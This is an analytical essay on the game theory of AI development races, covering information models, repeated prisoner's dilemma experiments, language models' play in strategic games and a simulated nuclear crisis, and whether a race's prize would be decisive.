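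A team that knows only its own capability can't respond to the gap between it and its rival. It takes risks if it is weak, because it is then likely to be behind, and plays safe if it is strong. A weak team can win only if both are weak, which happens a quarter of the time when capability has a range of 4. With the same range, the two teams are within 1 of each other 44% of the time, so dangerous races are more common when the teams know each other's capability. A team that doesn't know even its own capability has less reason to gamble, because it can't tell whether it is weak.

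Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "we'd be better off not knowing", but their model has exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, as in the last row, it is safer for both teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Adding teams can also undo the benefit of ignorance. With a range of 2 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five, all without information, raises the risk from zero to 60%.

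### When luck decides

The best score always wins in that model, so two level teams that know each other's capability drop all safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of its assumptions but added luck. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

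They call m the *decisiveness* of the race, meaning how reliably a lead produces victory, not how much the loser has left afterward. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and over 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' race.

Luck matters most to rivals that know they are level. With an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level of 2/m, up to a maximum of 1. Safety is 10% at an m of 20, 50% at 4, and 100% at 2 or below. Rivals choose more safety when m is low because cutting corners then improves their odds too little to justify the danger.

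Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it is more dangerous for states to know both capabilities than to know only their own, but only in highly decisive races. In their main illustration, with an enmity of 0.9 and a range of 1.44, this holds when decisiveness, m, is above about 6. Below that, knowing both is safer, because states that know they are close become much more careful as luck plays a larger part, while those that know only their own capability adjust slowly. Even in the most decisive races, secrecy about rivals' capabilities may make little difference to safety. With no luck at all, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the risk at about 49% in both conditions for these values. States that don't know even their own capability are still at least as safe as those that do.

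The results so far assume that only the winner's safety affects the risk of disaster. If the loser's tests are just as dangerous, states that don't know any capabilities, including their own, halve their safety at an enmity of 1, unless they were fully safe to begin with. Each state's caution still lowers its own performance by as much as before, but the state now controls only half of the risk.

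Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of information with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, apparently hoping that the United States would give up. American planners couldn't see the real arsenal and feared they were far behind, so they sped up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would probably have slowed this race, but it sped up the space race. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they were close behind, and they launched their own satellite four months later.

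Such cases fit the model but can't test it, because the races also differed in their stakes and politics. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, followers tended to rush, which conflicts with the model's prediction that states ease off when they know they are far behind. However, the experiment's rules gave followers no way to quit.

Decisiveness may rise as a race goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long a bomb would take and had begun to keep their work secret. They later carried out the first test even though some of the physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. If developers near the end of an AI race likewise learn exactly which steps remain, luck will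 do the least to sustain restraint in the final rounds, when backward induction gives them the most reason to abandon it.

In both of these models, states choose their safety only once and nobody can punish a rival for cutting it, so information can't help them enforce restraint. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about secrecy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can respond to each other. Suppose a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for six months, and safety research advances at 60% of the firms' top speed. A firm that secretly exceeds the safe pace set by that research can then build a lead worth up to 2.4 months of full-speed work before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead if both race afterward.

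The length of the delay matters only when the risk of disaster is intermediate. The firms can then sustain a safe pace only if the delay is short. If the risk is low enough, they can't do so at any delay, and if it is high enough, they can at every delay. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in outside evaluators who work within the firms and report on models before their release.

Both conclusions can hold in the same race. While many rounds remain, rivals that can see each other's progress can respond to a breach before it becomes a large lead. In the last round there is no time left to respond, so the situation is close to the one Armstrong and colleagues describe. Rivals that have opened their laboratories to inspection may hold back for longer, then cut more corners at the end if inspectors report that they are level.

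## What people and language models do when the end is known or likely

People who know that a prisoner's dilemma will last ten rounds rarely defect from the start. Most learn with practice to cooperate until shortly before the end. They start to defect a little earlier as they gain more practice, but in the longest experiment this shift stopped after about a week, and most of the cooperation remained.

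### Learning to defect earlier

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year students play 25 games of ten rounds each. Each player earned 60 pfennigs a round if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 145 and the other lost 50. The students sat in separate rooms and believed they met a new opponent in every game, although they rotated among five. They knew which round was the last, and defecting in it earned more whatever the opponent did. The experiment therefore tested whether people reason backward from a known last round and expect others to do the same.

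The students didn't cooperate reliably at first. In each of the first eight games, at most seven of the 18 pairs cooperated for four or more rounds and then, once either player defected, both defected until the end. From game 13 onward, at least 15 pairs did so in each game. The students learned to cooperate before they discovered the advantage of defecting near the end. Selten and Stoecker took this as evidence against the theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which doubt about the rival produces the pattern of cooperation followed by defection from the first game.

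The students then gradually planned to defect earlier. On average, they intended to start defecting in round 9.2 in game 13 and in round 7.4 by game 25, a shift of about one round every seven games. The six groups differed widely, with final averages between rounds 5.5 and 9.0.

Selten and Stoecker explained the shift with a simple rule that doesn't require backward induction. Students whose opponent defected before they had planned to sometimes plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. Students who defected in the same round as their opponent may also plan to defect a round earlier, but are less likely to. Students who defected first sometimes wait a round longer next time, because they can't tell how long the opponent would have kept cooperating. Students moved in a direction that the rule excludes in only 21 of 585 cases.

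Defection thus began earlier from one game to the next as the students reacted to what had just happened to them. Developers in a one-time race have no earlier races to learn from, so their restraint would unravel from the end only if they reasoned backward from it, which the students showed little sign of doing.

### How the payoffs set the pace

At the students' average rate, cooperation would have disappeared by about game 70, though Selten and Stoecker thought it might instead settle at a stable level. Other experiments seemed to contradict the trend. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, for example, the first defection came later as players gained experience.

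*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyzed the raw data from 340 participants in five experiments, including Andreoni and Miller's. The table gives the range of averages for the games of eight or ten rounds, which used seven sets of payoffs.

| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Players who cooperate in round 1 | 36–61% | 63–93% |
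| Players who cooperate in the last round | 14–37% | 0–27% |
| Average round of the first defection | 1.5–4.6 | 3.5–7.4 |

Two kinds of learning pull these averages in opposite directions. Beginners often switch between cooperation and defection. With experience they settle on a *threshold strategy*, in which they cooperate until a planned round or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Less than half of the play in the first game fits such a strategy, but more than three quarters does in the last game of all but one set. As the erratic early defections disappear, the average first defection moves later. Meanwhile, players who already have a threshold move it earlier, because the best reply to somebody who defects from round 8 is to defect from round 7.

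The centipede game leaves out the first kind of learning because its rules allow only threshold strategies. A player can pass or end the game but can't defect and then return to cooperation. Embrey and colleagues therefore warn that behavior in the two games may change for different reasons, at least in the short run.

The first-game column is probably the better guide to a race that happens once. Beginners cooperated in the last round more often than experienced players did, so they were not reasoning backward from the end. But between 39% and 64% of them still defected in round 1.

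Embrey and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which undergraduates at New York University played up to 30 games. They varied the number of rounds per game and the payoffs. Players always earned 51 points each if both cooperated and 39 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 63 points and the cooperator 22 in the "easy" version, compared with 87 and 5 in the "difficult" version.

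They summarized each version by asking how confident a player must be in the opponent. Suppose a player considers only two plans: to follow a trigger strategy through all H rounds, or to defect in every round. The trigger strategy is the better plan if the chance that the opponent also follows it is at least

(P − S) / ((H − 1)(R − P) − (T − R) + (P − S)).

For ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this comes to 1/17, or about 6%. The results show how closely first-round cooperation tracks the required confidence:

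| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, games 16–30 | Cooperation in the last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

People seem to cooperate more in longer games mainly because cooperation is worth more in them, while the most that a trusting player can lose to a defector stays the same. Many researchers had assumed instead that people lose their way in a longer chain of reasoning. The two middle rows are evidence against this, because the difficult game with eight rounds takes twice as many steps of backward induction as the easy game with four but produced about the same cooperation in round 1.

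In the easy eight-round game, cooperation in round 1 was still close to 90% at the end of the experiment. But among pairs that got past the first round still cooperating, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved one round earlier every ten games. Embrey and colleagues then fitted a learning model to each student and simulated many more games. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% after long experience, and some cooperation remained after 1,000 games. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. When the researchers gave the simulated students from the easy eight-round game the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% within 50 games, so the payoffs mattered more than differences between the students.

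A decisive prize changes these payoffs. Suppose the ten-round game that requires 6% confidence also has a prize of 100, and the first developer to rush alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70% and keeps that advantage to the finish. Rushing at once against a rival with a trigger strategy now brings 34 points on top of an even share of the prize: 5 from the first round, 9 from the other nine rounds, and 20 from the higher chance of winning. Ten rounds of joint restraint bring only 30 on top of the same share, so rushing is better even for a developer that is certain of its rival's strategy. With 13 rounds, restraint can be the better choice, but it requires 91% confidence. If people respond to a prize as the students in Embrey and colleagues' experiment responded to points, most would rush from the beginning, even if they had never heard of backward induction.

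### A month of the same game

Neither laboratory experiment with students lasted long enough to show whether cooperation would disappear. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to play on 20 consecutive weekdays. Each day, participants played 20 ten-round games, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1 and a new random partner for each game. Of the 113 people who started, 94 finished, playing an average of 375 games each.

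For the first week, play followed the familiar pattern, with the first defection coming a little earlier each day. Around the seventh day this stopped, and the distribution of first defections stayed stable from then on. Overall cooperation never fell below 84%.

The explanation seems to be that 36 of the 94 players hardly ever defected first. From day 7 to day 20, each of them followed a trigger strategy through all ten rounds in at least 80% of games. As a result, they earned less than the other players every day from the second day on. In a survey after the experiment, some of these resilient cooperators cited fairness or their partner's welfare, some thought cooperation was in their own long-run interest, and some gave no reason. Other players had begun with similar intentions but given up. One described being cheated in the final rounds "over and over again", and then defecting in round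 10, later in round 9 and finally in round 8.

A minority of resilient cooperators, who never defect first, can stop the drift toward earlier defection. Suppose they make up 40% of players and the other 60% defect from round 8. A player who defects from round 7 gets 46 points against either type. A player who waits until round 10 gets 52 points against a resilient cooperator and 42 against anyone else, which also averages 46. If the 60% defect from round 7 instead, waiting until round 10 yields an average of 44.8 points, while defecting from round 6 yields only 44. Defecting earlier is now worse because it gives up too many rounds of mutual cooperation with the resilient cooperators.

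Mao and colleagues' simulations gave a similar result. Without resilient cooperators, cooperation unraveled to the first round within 400 games. When 40% of players were resilient cooperators, it was still stable after 4,000 games. Cooperation eventually collapsed if their share was below about 10%, but above that even the self-interested players cooperated for part of each game.

This is good evidence that, as Kreps and colleagues argued, self-interested players will cooperate for a long time if enough of the others are reciprocators. It also shows that real reciprocators can be common. But the conditions favored cooperation. The payoffs were mild, the games were fairly long, and the players could have guessed that they would meet the same few dozen people again.

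Resilient players also lost little when a partner defected. A player who cooperated to the end against someone who defected from round 9 got 44 points instead of 50, and started the next game level with everyone else. A developer that lost a decisive prize this way would be out of the next game, so a series of such races would remove the kind of players who kept cooperation stable in these games.

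Even 40% may be too few if there is a prize. Under the earlier formula, which assumes a rival either reciprocates or rushes at once, a developer facing those odds needs two remaining rounds to justify restraint when there is no prize, 17 when the prize is 100, and 152 when it is 1,000.

### Known ends and random ends

All these players knew which round was the last. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) tested how much that matters by comparing games of a fixed length with games that a die roll could end after any round. He matched their expected lengths to separate the effect of an uncertain ending from that of a longer game. A game with a 25% chance of ending after each round lasts four rounds on average, so he compared it with a game of exactly four. The 390 participants were students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who never met the same opponent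 twice. The figures below leave out each player's first three games under each rule.

| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of ending each round | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| 50% chance of ending each round | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Exactly two rounds | 13% | 7% | – | – |
| One round only | 9–10% | – | – | – |

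The last round of a fixed-length game looks almost the same as a game played once. Students partly anticipated this and cooperated less even in the first round when the end was fixed. The difference grew with experience, as cooperation in the four-round game fell from 32% in the first game to about 21% in the tenth, while it rose slightly in the matching game with a random end.

Dal Bó also tested the theory's prediction about which hazards are too high for cooperation. In half of the sessions, the payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, which can support joint cooperation up to a hazard of 46%. In the other half, they were 100, 75, 45 and 10, which raises the limit to 55%. At a hazard of 50%, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set of payoffs and in 19% with the second. At a hazard of 25%, which is below both limits, the figures were 21% and 26%. In *The Evolution of Cooperation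 in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette likewise found that cooperation falls to low levels as players gain experience if the hazard is too high for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

Even at a hazard of 25%, however, Dal Bó's students both defected in nearly half of all rounds.

Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found a much weaker effect. Their 80 students at Royal Holloway, in England, each played one game with a single partner, for payoffs of 1,000, 800, 350 and 50. Every game lasted at least 22 rounds, and the games differed only in the rule for what happened after that.

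| What the students knew | Cooperation over the first 22 rounds |
|---|---|
| The game ends after round 22 | 42% |
| The game lasts at least 22 rounds | 51% |
| After round 22, each further round has a chance of 1 in 6 | 60% |
| After round 22, each further round has a chance of 5 in 6 | 61% |

None of the differences were statistically significant. However, the known end clearly caused cooperation to drop over the last three rounds, while the other rules did not.

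The third row directly tests unraveling without a deadline. With these payoffs, cooperation can last only if the hazard is at most 69%. The hazard after round 22 was 83%, so cooperation should unravel from there back to round 1. In the fourth row the hazard was 17%, so cooperation could have lasted. The students cooperated equally often in both, so the high hazard after round 22 apparently made no difference to them, even though they knew about it from the beginning.

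Dal Bó's result is much stronger partly because his students had more practice. They played up to ten games under each rule, and most of the learning happened in games he left out of the main comparison. Normann and Wallace's students had no earlier game to learn from. Normann and Wallace suggest in *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation*, the version they published in 2012, that people may need such practice before backward induction affects how they play.

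The payoffs also differed. By Embrey and colleagues' formula, a player in Normann and Wallace's game needed only about 3% confidence in the partner, compared with 31% or 35% in Dal Bó's four-round game. Normann and Wallace also had only ten pairs under each rule, so chance played a larger part. When the end was known, three pairs cooperated almost always and three hardly at all. With so much variation, even a gap between 42% and 61% is weak evidence.

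Developers in a single race resemble the inexperienced players more than the practiced ones, so they may well ignore an end that is 20 rounds away. But inexperience protects them less as the end approaches, since even Normann and Wallace's students noticed a known last round when it was three rounds away.

Cooperation can also survive a known end if players can respond fast enough. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), Friedman and Oprea let people change their choice at any moment during a game of exactly 60 seconds, with payoffs accumulating continuously. In most versions, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. When they divided the minute into eight rounds, the rate was less than half as high. People cooperated more as the rounds got shorter, and with one-second rounds the results were close to those of continuous play.

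Shorter rounds don't stop backward induction, so faster responses must have helped cooperation in another way. A player who defects first gains only until the other reacts, so a fast reaction leaves little to gain. Embrey and colleagues see this as support for Radner's idea that players settle for nearly the best result. Faster reactions would not shrink a decisive prize.

The money at stake in these experiments was small. Dal Bó's students could gain at most 17.5 cents in a round by defecting alone instead of cooperating, and the players in Mao and colleagues' experiment earned about two cents a round in total. Everybody kept what they had earned, and most soon began a new game. Fernández Domingos and Han's race had a prize for the winner but no known end. None of these experiments combined a known last round with a prize that leaves the loser nothing.

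### Language models

Developers and governments may increasingly ask AI systems for strategic advice, so how those systems play matters. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in tournaments against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and before each move the prompt stated the probability that the game would end after that round. With these payoffs, joint restraint can last only if that probability is at most 50%.

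| Chance of ending each round | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts and almost stopped cooperating once the hazard was above the limit, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cooperated even more. After each phase of a tournament, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. At the 75% hazard, GPT-4o-mini had no copies left by the third of five phases, while Gemini went from two copies to 16.

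Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small models, and a model's cooperation rate depends partly on which opponents it meets. Still, a difference between 2% and 96% is hard to explain by opponents alone. The two companies' models faced the same rules and read the same instructions, so the difference suggests that knowing a rival uses a language model is little help in predicting how the rival will behave near the end.

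A game can't show whether a model reasons backward from a known last round if the game ends at random or the model doesn't know when it will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could send each other messages kept cooperating in 89% to 95% of choices through round 15. The first version of the paper compared this with the prediction that nobody should cooperate if everyone knows the game will end by then, but the prompts never mentioned the limit on rounds. The corrected version treats the game as one with an unknown end, where sustained cooperation can be an equilibrium.

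*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) varied what the models knew about the end of the game. Small models, and models of any size that hadn't been further trained to follow instructions, played the same way whether or not the game had a known end. A larger model changed its overall play, but it showed no particular tendency to defect in the last round, whereas people show a partial one. The paper concludes that this model associates a finite game with a certain style of play and doesn't reason backward from the last round. However, the paper tested only fairly small models and acknowledges that leading models have defected in the last round in other tests.

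Language models vary widely in how they handle the last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models in games of ten rounds. Some cooperated and then defected at the end. Others still cooperated in round 10, and their written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. Others defected throughout, whatever the opponent did. The paper puts human cooperation in the final round at 10% to 20%. The results don't show whether the models that cooperated to the end were following something like a norm of fairness or had failed to apply backward induction. The difference matters to a rival because a better model might correct the failure.

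The closest test to a race with a final prize is a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers fighting over territory. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine of the 21 games had no stated deadline. In the other 12, the scenario set a final turn, and whoever was behind at that point lost for good.

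GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's highest score in a game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Claude's median stayed at about 850 in both conditions, but it won all six of its open-ended games and only two of six with a deadline. Half of the games with a deadline ended within two turns of it.

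In one of them, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. One of the simulation's random accidents turned this attack into all-out war. Payne found that models facing certain defeat at the deadline escalated rather than accept it, much as the followers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to rush.

Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular stories, such as the survival of a regime, so he can't fully separate the two effects. There were also few games, and the models were playing for territory and victory, with no agreement to keep. The experiment shows that a model's behavior can change drastically when a game has a final turn, but not how large the effect of the deadline alone would be.

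Escalation at the end did not lead the other side to escalate sooner, although backward induction would require it to. One turn before the deadline in one game, Claude held a commanding lead and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. In its written reasoning on the final turn of two other games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats. In one of these games, it considered that this record might hide preparations for a nuclear strike, but still predicted something milder. Claude and Gemini both forecast the last turn from earlier ones, when GPT-5.2 still had later turns to consider. Working backward from the deadline would have given them a reason to strike first, and restraint would have ended sooner.

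## Whether the prize is decisive and final

In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 could escalate on the final turn without facing retaliation because the game then stopped. Real races have no rule that stops the loser from responding. In a race to build advanced AI, whether the loser could still respond depends on how much the winner gains and how long the winner keeps its lead.

A decisive and final prize would give the winner a *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because it may also require safety from attack. By that standard, neither superpower had a decisive advantage in the later Cold War, although each could destroy the other.

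People who call a race "winner takes all" may mean that only one side can win, that nobody can undo the win, or that the losers can't punish the winner. The launch of Sputnik fits the first two descriptions, because only one country could launch the first satellite and nobody could undo the Soviet Union's achievement, but the United States was still free to respond. Unraveling depends on whether the losers can punish the winner. If they could make the winner regret rushing, restraint could be the better choice even in the last round, however permanent the victory.

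### How a small lead could become decisive

The main reason to think the prize is final is that AI may speed up its own development. Suppose the first generation of a new kind of AI takes eight months to build, and each generation then builds the next in half the time: four months, two months, one month and so on. The leader starts one month before its rival. After 15 months, the leader has finished four generations and the rival three. The leader finishes another four in less than a month, while the rival is still working on its fourth. If every generation took eight months, the leader would never be more than one generation ahead.

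Physical limits would eventually stop this acceleration, and the leader's advantage is decisive only if it is large enough by then. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for a decisive military advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work. Military capability would have to leap ahead very quickly, because rivals could otherwise build their own systems or intervene before the leader finished. The new AI would also have to defeat existing deterrents, especially nuclear weapons.

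If the prize is both decisive and final, the loser has no next round. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes an argument of this kind, that the loser can't retaliate by building its own system "when the missiles are already in the air".

### Why the losers might still have a move

A lead may need to be very large before it is decisive. *Against racing to AGI* describes AI progress as a series of capability levels, in which a developer at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Followers have several ways to prevent such a large lead. They can train their own models on answers from the leader's model, a technique called *distillation*, or steal the model itself. On a five-step scale of computer security, where the top step means protection against the most capable state hackers, most estimates in 2025 put the AI companies at two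 or three. In the example above, a rival that stole the leader's eighth-generation model would gain five generations at once, provided it had the chips and skills to use the model.

The finish line may also be hard to identify. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people, is not a clear threshold. According to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), their essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that the effects of AI will depend on its gradual spread through society rather than on a sudden breakthrough. If they are right, building a system first matters less than putting it to use, which a slightly later rival can still do. Fast progress in AI's abilities doesn't refute this argument, because factories, armies and laws may still change slowly. But rivals will start rushing if both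 believe there is a finish line, even if there isn't one.

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that a loser would be helpless. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country seize much territory from a nuclear power. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States, but its bombs protect it from invasion, and the enormous American advantage in weapons has not forced it to give them up.

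Fearon considers several ways AI might cancel the protection that a nuclear arsenal gives a country, and describes an obstacle to each. If AI made missile defense perfect, a threatened country could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. If AI could hack into launch systems, the country could disconnect them from outside networks. A surprise attack on hidden weapons would have to work the first time, and nobody could test it realistically. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident that anyone can judge what AI could do here. They compare people guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

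Even if deterrents survive, they don't directly stop anyone from rushing. A nuclear power can credibly threaten to retaliate against an invasion, but a threat to start a nuclear war because a rival skipped its safety tests is much harder to believe. Carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than backing down, as with the price war that Selten's chain store threatens in the last town. A surviving deterrent can still limit how much the winner takes. If the race ends at random, a smaller prize lets restraint last even when the chance of the race ending in any given round is higher. In the known last round of a prisoner's dilemma, however, both sides would rush even for a small prize.

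Governments can also try to make a rival's victory less final. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to advanced AI, rather than racing to build it or trying to slow it down. Part of the strategy is to develop the means to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. A country that could counter those forces would have less to fear from coming second.

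### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the first country to build atomic bombs, and the only one to have them from the summer of 1945 until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. The monopoly lasted just four years, and the Soviet Union was never helpless during that time.

The United States gained surprisingly little from its nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The Americans and their allies supplied the city by air for almost a year and didn't use the bomb. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen in mid-1947, too few to be sure of winning a war. The Soviet army could have responded to a nuclear attack by overrunning much of Western Europe, so the loser of the nuclear race could punish the winner without a bomb of its own.

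In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and inspect the rest, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls afterward, and it refused to give up its veto.

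Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The American proposal required the Soviet Union to open its laboratories and stop its program while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet proposal required the United States to destroy its bombs with no way to check whether a secret Soviet program continued. Historians still argue about whether either government seriously wanted an agreement, but even two sincere governments would have had trouble finding a sequence of steps that left neither exposed. Rendall and colleagues expect proposals for an international AI monopoly to meet some of the same obstacles.

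The Americans also misjudged how much time they had. In 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. Spies had helped shorten the race. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the American bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

An AI monopoly could turn out differently from the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted four years. An atomic bomb doesn't help anyone build a better bomb, so the American lead didn't grow by itself. If AI speeds up its own development, the leader may need far less than four years to gain a decisive advantage. AI might also offer ways to subdue a rival without killing millions of people, and a government that would reject nuclear war might be willing to use them. On the other hand, an AI monopoly might be easier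 to lose, because a spy can copy a trained model outright. The Soviet Union had the design of an American bomb but still had to build reactors to make the plutonium.

### A disaster that hurts both sides

The earlier condition for restraint in a race with a random end was based on a hazard h, a prize V and an edge a from rushing alone in the last round. It did not include the possibility of a disaster that would hurt both developers. Suppose now that a disaster destroys the prize with probability d if both developers rush in the deciding round, and that a lone rusher causes no disaster.

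After a breach, both developers rush until the end. Each one's expected share of the prize in later rounds then falls from V/2 to (1 − d)V/2. The race continues past the current round with probability 1 − h, so the developer that commits the breach also loses (1 − h)dV/2 on average. Restraint can last if

(T − R) + haV ≤ (R − P)(1 − h)/h + (1 − h)dV/2.

Both sides of the inequality now grow with the prize. When V is very large, the ordinary payoffs hardly matter, V cancels out, and the condition becomes

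h ≤ d/(d + 2a).

With the standard payoffs and an a of 0.2, the highest hazards at which restraint can last are:

| Prize | No disaster | Disaster risk of 1% | Disaster risk of 10% | Disaster risk of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 24% | 30% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 9.0% | 10% | 22% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 3.1% | 4.4% | 20% | 43% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 2.4% | 20% | 43% |

With a 10% risk of disaster, restraint can survive a hazard of 20% no matter how large the prize is, because a breach endangers the same prize that motivates it. The threat that supports this restraint stays credible up to a disaster risk of about 40%. Above that, a developer facing a large prize would rather let its rival rush alone, and keep a 30% chance of winning safely, than rush too.

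The protection is much weaker if the advantage from one breach lasts until the race ends. Rushing first then raises a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Even if both developers rush from then on, with a 10% risk of disaster, the first to rush has a 63% chance of a safe win. If the prize is very large, restraint cannot last at any hazard unless the risk of disaster exceeds 29%.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that the danger begins as soon as either country speeds up, and that both countries then bear an expected cost, c, whoever wins. If V is the difference in payoff between coming first and coming second, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma when aV is greater than c and has two equilibria when aV is less than c.

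They also study a version in which AGI may arrive in any round and a country that speeds up triggers permanent racing. For a very large prize, their formula allows restraint up to a hazard of c/(aV), which is 25% if c is 5% of the prize. The 10% disaster risk in the table also gives each developer an expected loss of 5% of the prize, but restraint there lasts only up to a hazard of 20% because a developer that rushes alone bears no risk. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

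### When the last round stops being a prisoner's dilemma

In a known last round, the danger of later joint rushing can't deter anyone, so restraint is possible only if rushing is dangerous enough even when just one developer does it. Suppose any rushing in that round, by one developer or both, leads to disaster with probability r.

If both developers hold back, each has a 50% chance of winning. A developer that rushes alone would win 70% of the time if there were no disaster, so its chance of a safe win is 0.7(1 − r), where r is the chance that rushing causes a disaster. If a disaster is no worse than losing, rushing alone is worse than holding back once r is above 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. If winning is worth 1, losing 0, and a disaster −1, the expected value of rushing alone is 0.7(1 − r) − r, and the limit falls to 0.2/1.7, or about 12%.

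| How bad a disaster is | Risk above which rushing alone stops paying |
|---|---|
| No worse than losing | 29% |
| As bad as winning is good | 12% |
| 10 times as bad as winning is good | 1.9% |
| 100 times as bad as winning is good | 0.2% |

Above these limits, the last round is a stag hunt. If the rival rushes, the danger exists anyway, and a developer improves its odds by rushing too. Mutual restraint and mutual rushing are both equilibria, so backward induction no longer has a single outcome to start from.

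The developers still have to trust each other. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good and the risk of one is 15%, a developer should hold back only if it is at least 76% confident that its rival will too. It needs 53% confidence if the risk is 20%, and only 13% if the risk is 50%. Developers that agree on the payoffs but disagree about the risk may act differently, and one that sees little risk will rush and give the other a reason to do the same.

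*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* extends this kind of calculation to races in which one country is ahead. Each country either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. In the version where the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part, the paper's formulas imply that two level countries can sustain a joint pause if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A country would pause while its rival races only if a catastrophe were about nine times as bad as winning is good.

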